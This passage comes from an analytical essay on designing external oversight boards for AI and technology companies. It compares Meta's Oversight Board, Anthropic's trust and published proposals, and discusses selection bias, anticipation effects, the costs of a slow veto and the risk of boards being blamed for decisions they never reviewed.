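Protecting a board from management is useful only if the board has power over decisions, since a company could give its board excellent job security and never send it an important question. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors but have no publicly known success against management. Axon's advisers stopped a project for several months with almost no protection.

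### How the published advice compares

Schuett and colleagues divide board design into five choices, covering responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They think no single design suits every company and that most of a board's value depends on its members. The table can't measure the quality of members, so it may overstate the importance of written rules.

One less familiar proposal is to make the board a contact point for whistleblowers. A trusted and well-known contact point might have alerted Meta's Oversight Board to the true scale of cross-check before the press reported it. Another proposal is to make an external board a separate legal entity with contracts at several companies, which would give it more experience.

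Yoshino and Lemos recommend a minimum set of features for AI companies:

- Irrevocable funding.
- Members from around the world with fixed, staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause.
- Published decisions with reasons.
- A defined remit that can adapt as the company changes, and a duty to act.
- A clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both.

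The table supports much of this, especially the public response. But the list closely matches the design of their own board, and it leaves out two powers whose absence has hurt that board most. One is a right to inspect the company's records, which might have revealed the scale of cross-check. The other is a requirement that the company consult the board before a major change, which would have covered the end of fact-checking. An adaptable remit might eventually include both, but only if the company agreed to add them.

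Yoshino and Lemos also want boards to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law. Among the bodies in the table, only Meta's board does this, so the comparison can't show how much it helps. Human rights law gives a good deal of guidance on removing a political post but less on how much hacking ability is too much for a model on general release, so an AI board would probably need technical standards as well.

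Their colleague Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, also draws on experience at Meta's board to assess what AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The image suits credible commitment because he also told the sailors to ignore him if he begged for release. By that standard, Meta has bound itself fairly firmly on individual posts but hardly at all on its general policies.

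Nossel's earlier essay, *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, criticised the document that Anthropic uses to guide its models' behaviour for being about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's objection that the document has no enforcement mechanism. A board that can only interpret such a document would also be unable to enforce it, because Anthropic could accept the board's interpretation and still release the model.

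The Oversight Board also wrote an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board asks for oversight bodies that are independent of the company, have diverse members and do not work in isolation.

Yoshino, Lemos and Nossel are all recommending their own board, which would look more successful if AI companies copied it. Their advice may still be right, but their admissions about the board's flaws deserve more weight than their praise. Yoshino and Lemos concede that the board is "far from perfect".

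People outside the board put more emphasis on access. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance, including the one from the AI Evaluator Forum. All four treat independent oversight as essential, although few people signed more than one. Evaluators have interests too, since better access and secure funding would help their organisations. Each group tends to recommend the protections it already has or would like to have, so a company would do well to combine their recommendations.

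### Few cases and willing companies

Seven features that can each be present or absent allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the table has only thirteen rows. The features also tend to occur together. Meta's board has most of them and Google's council had almost none, so comparing the two can't show which feature made the difference. Reporters also prefer to cover councils that end in a public fight. For these reasons, the table is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how much each feature matters.

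A company that is willing to accept limits may also choose a stronger board. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a powerful external board, so those that do are probably unusual. Suppose cautious companies drop half of their risky plans after a serious warning and other companies drop a tenth, whichever kind of board they have. If the cautious companies set up boards with a veto and the others set up advisory boards, the boards with a veto will appear five times as effective, even though the veto has no effect.

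Comparing the same company under different rules partly avoids this problem. Meta obeyed its board on posts but made a much larger policy change without consulting it, so the difference cannot come from Meta being more or less cautious than another company. It could still come from the stakes, since posts matter less to Meta's business.

Rules imposed by outsiders also provide good evidence, because they apply to companies that would not have volunteered. Congress made review compulsory for the Atomic Energy Commission, and two attorneys general made OpenAI strengthen its committee's terms. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety and security. If one state required this and a similar state did not, researchers could compare what happened to launches in each. So far, only the Gujarat experiment has eliminated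 the selection problem, and it tested auditors rather than boards.

### Influence that leaves no trace

If managers drop plans because they expect a refusal, the trust and OpenAI's committee could be the most powerful bodies in the table, despite their thin public records.

Meta's board offers a rare chance to observe a company anticipating a ruling, because Meta often reverses its decision once the board shortlists a case. The board may then issue a short summary decision instead of a full ruling. Meta might have corrected many of these errors anyway. To test this, the board could list 100 similar cases, tell Meta about a random 50, and compare how many Meta reverses in each group. If Meta reversed 60% of the cases it was told about and 20% of the others, the board's attention would account for the difference of 40 percentage points.

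Boards can also avoid giving advice that they expect managers to reject. *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, an essay whose abstract appears in The Living Library, argues that the board's desire for influence led it to favour consensus and simplicity over addressing the hardest questions.

The public record looks the same whether managers are anticipating the board or the board is anticipating managers, but private records should differ. In the first case, managers' early launch plans should become more cautious over time. In the second, the board's final advice should be milder than its first drafts. A company that wanted to prove its board was effective could deposit dated copies of the plans and the advice, including drafts, with an outside archive and let researchers read them after a few years.

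### The costs of a slow or mistaken veto

Meta's board may take up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Six months would be a long time to hold back an AI model. The board also has an expedited process with a 30-day limit, but Meta can make interim decisions while it waits.

A delay can harm the public as well as the company. Suppose the medicines assistant would prevent three deaths a month by correcting dangerous prescriptions. Two more months of testing would mean six deaths it could have prevented. If there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw and the tests would find it half the time, the delay has a 10% chance of preventing the harm. On average, the delay saves lives overall only if the flaw would kill more than 60 people. Advisers who face blame for a harmful release but none for a delay may ask for the tests whether or not they would save lives overall.

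Schuett and colleagues warn that voting rules with a high quorum or a large required majority could bias a board towards inaction. Inaction can keep a useful product off the market if a release needs the board's approval, or let a dangerous one through if the release goes ahead unless the board objects.

Schuett and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which the company's directors can override the board by the same voting majority the board reached. If overrides were private, this would be a poor safeguard, because directors could use it whenever a veto became expensive. If the company had to publish the board's objection and the directors' reasons, the directors would have to accept responsibility openly. They could still correct a mistaken veto but could not easily blame the board for what followed.

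### A more convincing target for blame

Giving a board binding power could also make the board easier to blame. Blaming it is fair when its experts saw the product, had enough time and approved it.

Blaming a board is unfair when it had no power over the decision that caused the harm. After Meta's policy changes in January 2025, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, urged the entire Oversight Board to resign. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition thought Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". Resigning would have denied Meta the credibility of having a board, but would also have ended the board's rulings on posts and its public criticism of the new policies. The board stayed, and Meta later gave it more money, which either rewarded the board's patience or bought Meta more protection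 from criticism.

A company that wants to shift blame is therefore best served by a board that can veto decisions but doesn't have to be consulted. People will have heard that the board can stop the company, but few will know that managers never asked it. A public register could reduce this confusion with little extra work. Each quarter, the medicines company would list its major decisions, whether its panel had reviewed each one, and what the panel had advised. After a death, anyone could look up whether the panel had a chance to prevent it.
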